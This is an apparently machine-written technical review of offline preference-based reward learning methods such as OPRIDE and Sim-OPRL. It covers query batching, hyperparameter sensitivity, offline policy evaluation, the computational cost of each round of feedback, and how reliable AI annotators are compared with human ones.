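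Queries chosen in batches can also be redundant. If a program ranks all pairs by their current uncertainty and takes the top 100, many of those pairs may be nearly the same comparison, so one answer may make the other 99 much less informative.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid much of this loss by accounting for overlap within the batch, and their proof covers the delay in updating the reward model. If they waited for the determinant of the information matrix to grow tenfold instead of doubling, the maximum number of batches for a million rounds would fall from about 170 to about 50, but their regret bound would be about 2.2 times as large.

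### Tuning without trials

Users of offline methods have to choose penalty weights and decide when to stop training without testing the policy in the environment. Yang and colleagues show how much such choices can matter in OPRIDE. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in OPRIDE's standard discount rule, which applies a discount factor of 0.7 to the most uncertain 30% of state-action pairs.

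| Setting | Bin-picking | Faucet-close |
|---|---|---|
| OPRIDE, standard | 93.3 | 73.1 |
| Discount factor 0.6 | 87.8 | 58.2 |
| Discount factor 0.8 | 84.6 | 61.4 |
| 20% of pairs | 85.9 | 62.3 |
| 40% of pairs | 88.7 | 58.7 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 84.7 | 61.5 |

OPRIDE's standard values gave the highest score on all four tasks in both sets of tests. On faucet-close, three of the four changes to those values would put OPRIDE behind Information Directed Reward Learning, which ran with its original settings. Someone without a simulator could easily choose a neighbouring discount factor and lose more than ten points, although Yang and colleagues call the results robust to it.

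The right number of answers also varies by task. Going from 10 to 20 answers raised OPRIDE's score on the hammer task from 50.3 to 75.9, but on coffee-push the score went from 56.7 to 55.3. A user cannot tell from the stored data alone whether more answers will help.

Longer reward training can also make the policy less cautious about transitions. If a few answers are perfectly consistent, further training can keep increasing the fitted reward differences. Doubling all the fitted rewards doubles u_R but leaves u_T unchanged if the assumed maximum reward is fixed. With the same λ_T, the policy is then half as cautious about transitions, relative to the reward.

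### Evaluating a policy from old records

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. There are three common approaches.

- Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded trajectories that are likely under the new policy. In the earlier example of doctors who tossed a coin between two drugs every day, a million records would contain only about one match for a twenty-day course of drug 1. The analyst must also estimate how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment.
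- Model-based evaluation runs the policy in a learned simulator. If this is the simulator that trained the policy, it repeats any errors the policy has exploited. A second simulator fitted to other records helps with random errors but not with a symptom that nobody recorded.
- Fitted value evaluation learns the future reward of each action under the new policy. It needs fewer complete matches, but its estimates are unreliable for actions that the records rarely contain.

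In preference learning, all three also lack a recorded reward. Scoring policies with the learned reward model is partly circular, because training has already favoured policies that this model scores highly.

A project could instead ask people to compare simulated trajectories from policies trained with different penalty weights. If people prefer one policy 60% of the time, about 190 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is nearly as many answers as Sim-OPRL needed for the whole sepsis task. Since the simulator may be wrong, a hospital would also need a cautious trial before relying on the result.

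### What a round of feedback costs

The methods differ in how much training has to finish before people can answer the next question.

| Method | Training between rounds of answers | Questions per round in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OPRL | Seven reward networks | 1 in the mazes, 10 for HalfCheetah |
| OPRIDE | Two reward networks and their value functions | 1 |
| Sim-OPRL | Five reward networks and five policies | 4 in the star and grid problems, 100 for sepsis |
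| Lazy updates | One reward model, and a policy for each round of trajectories | Varies with the information collected |

Sim-OPRL needs three rounds to collect 225 answers in batches of 100. If it trains five policies before each round and one at the end, it trains 16 in total. With one answer per round, it would train 1,126. Both schedules are practical for small problems. Pace and colleagues ran all their experiments in less than 72 hours, mostly with small networks.

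OPRIDE saves time by giving its reward networks a shared backbone and separate final layers. For M networks with L layers, the computation per training sample is 1 + (M − 1)/L times that of one network, instead of M times. With ten networks of ten layers, this is 1.9 times instead of 10. On five tasks, increasing the ensemble from two members to ten raised the average running time from 1.04 to 1.26 hours.

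Training the value functions may become the larger burden. Yang and colleagues train them for 10,000 × c steps at the c-th query. If each query's steps are added to the earlier ones, ten queries take 550,000 steps in total and a hundred take 50.5 million.

Language models are large, which makes sharing one network across an ensemble even more attractive. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten separate reward models would take up about 90 GB, while ten output layers on one shared model take up 9.34 GB. But each member of the shared version has only 2,048 trainable weights. If the shared network doesn't capture a relevant feature of a response, none of the ten members will account for it, and their agreement will be misleading.

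When people answer the questions, waiting for them can take longer than the computation. If clinicians return their answers once a day, 200 questions take 200 days when asked one at a time, but two days in batches of 100. REGIME would need only one round of answers because it separates exploration from labelling. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use lazy updates, which also let annotators work in parallel. Their method still trains a policy in every round, which they acknowledge may be computationally demanding.

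### Who answered the questions

Most of the evidence on choosing queries comes from programs that already know the reward.

| Source of the answers | Experiments |
|---|---|
| The task's true reward | Pace and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and the main tests of Shin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues |
| A reward model or language model | Oh and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues |
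| Stored human answers | Zhao and Jun |
| People answering new questions | Smaller tests by Shin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Mu and colleagues |

Testing with a program instead of human annotators can hide how much work it takes to collect a large number of answers. Liang and colleagues used up to 10,000 answers from a program on one robot task, which would take a person about 56 hours at 20 seconds each. The program's answers were also noise-free, unlike those of real annotators, so a method's ranking in these tests may not hold when people give the answers.

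Yang and colleagues used 750 human answers per game in their Atari tests, so the results do not confirm that ten human answers are enough. Their paper describes only questions selected by OPRIDE's rule, so it is unclear which questions people answered for the competing methods.

Success is also harder to define when people answer the queries. Game scores are a reasonable measure if everyone wants to win, but they don't measure whether a system has learned a preference that differs from the score. Shin and colleagues came closer to testing this by having six volunteers teach a policy to orbit a maze. All six succeeded, although the researchers had chosen the behaviour in advance.

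### AI annotators

A language model can label thousands of pairs while a clinician reads a few. It can also report a confidence level, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* suggests. If the reported probability matched the share of people who prefer each response, a single label of 73% would imply a reward difference of 1. Twenty human answers would give only a rough estimate of that share. But a model's confidence in a judgement may be very different from the share of people who agree with it.

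Agreement rates between AI and human annotators are hard to interpret because people sometimes disagree with each other. Suppose each person chooses the better response 75% of the time, an AI annotator does so 90% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The AI agrees with a given person on 70% of pairs, while two people agree on only 62.5%. A 70% agreement rate can come from a good annotator like this one or from a poor one that shares people's mistakes, such as a preference for longer answers.

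The choice of pairs also affects how often an AI annotator agrees with people. If it agrees with them on 90% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones, its agreement is 84% on a sample with 80% clear pairs, but 60% when the selection rule picks only close pairs. The project should therefore measure agreement on the pairs its rule selects. Estimating a rate near 70% to within three points takes about 900 human-labelled pairs, more than the entire budget in many of the control experiments.

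Collecting more labels from the same AI does not remove its biases. For sepsis, an AI annotator would also replace the clinician's medical knowledge, which was the reason for asking a clinician.
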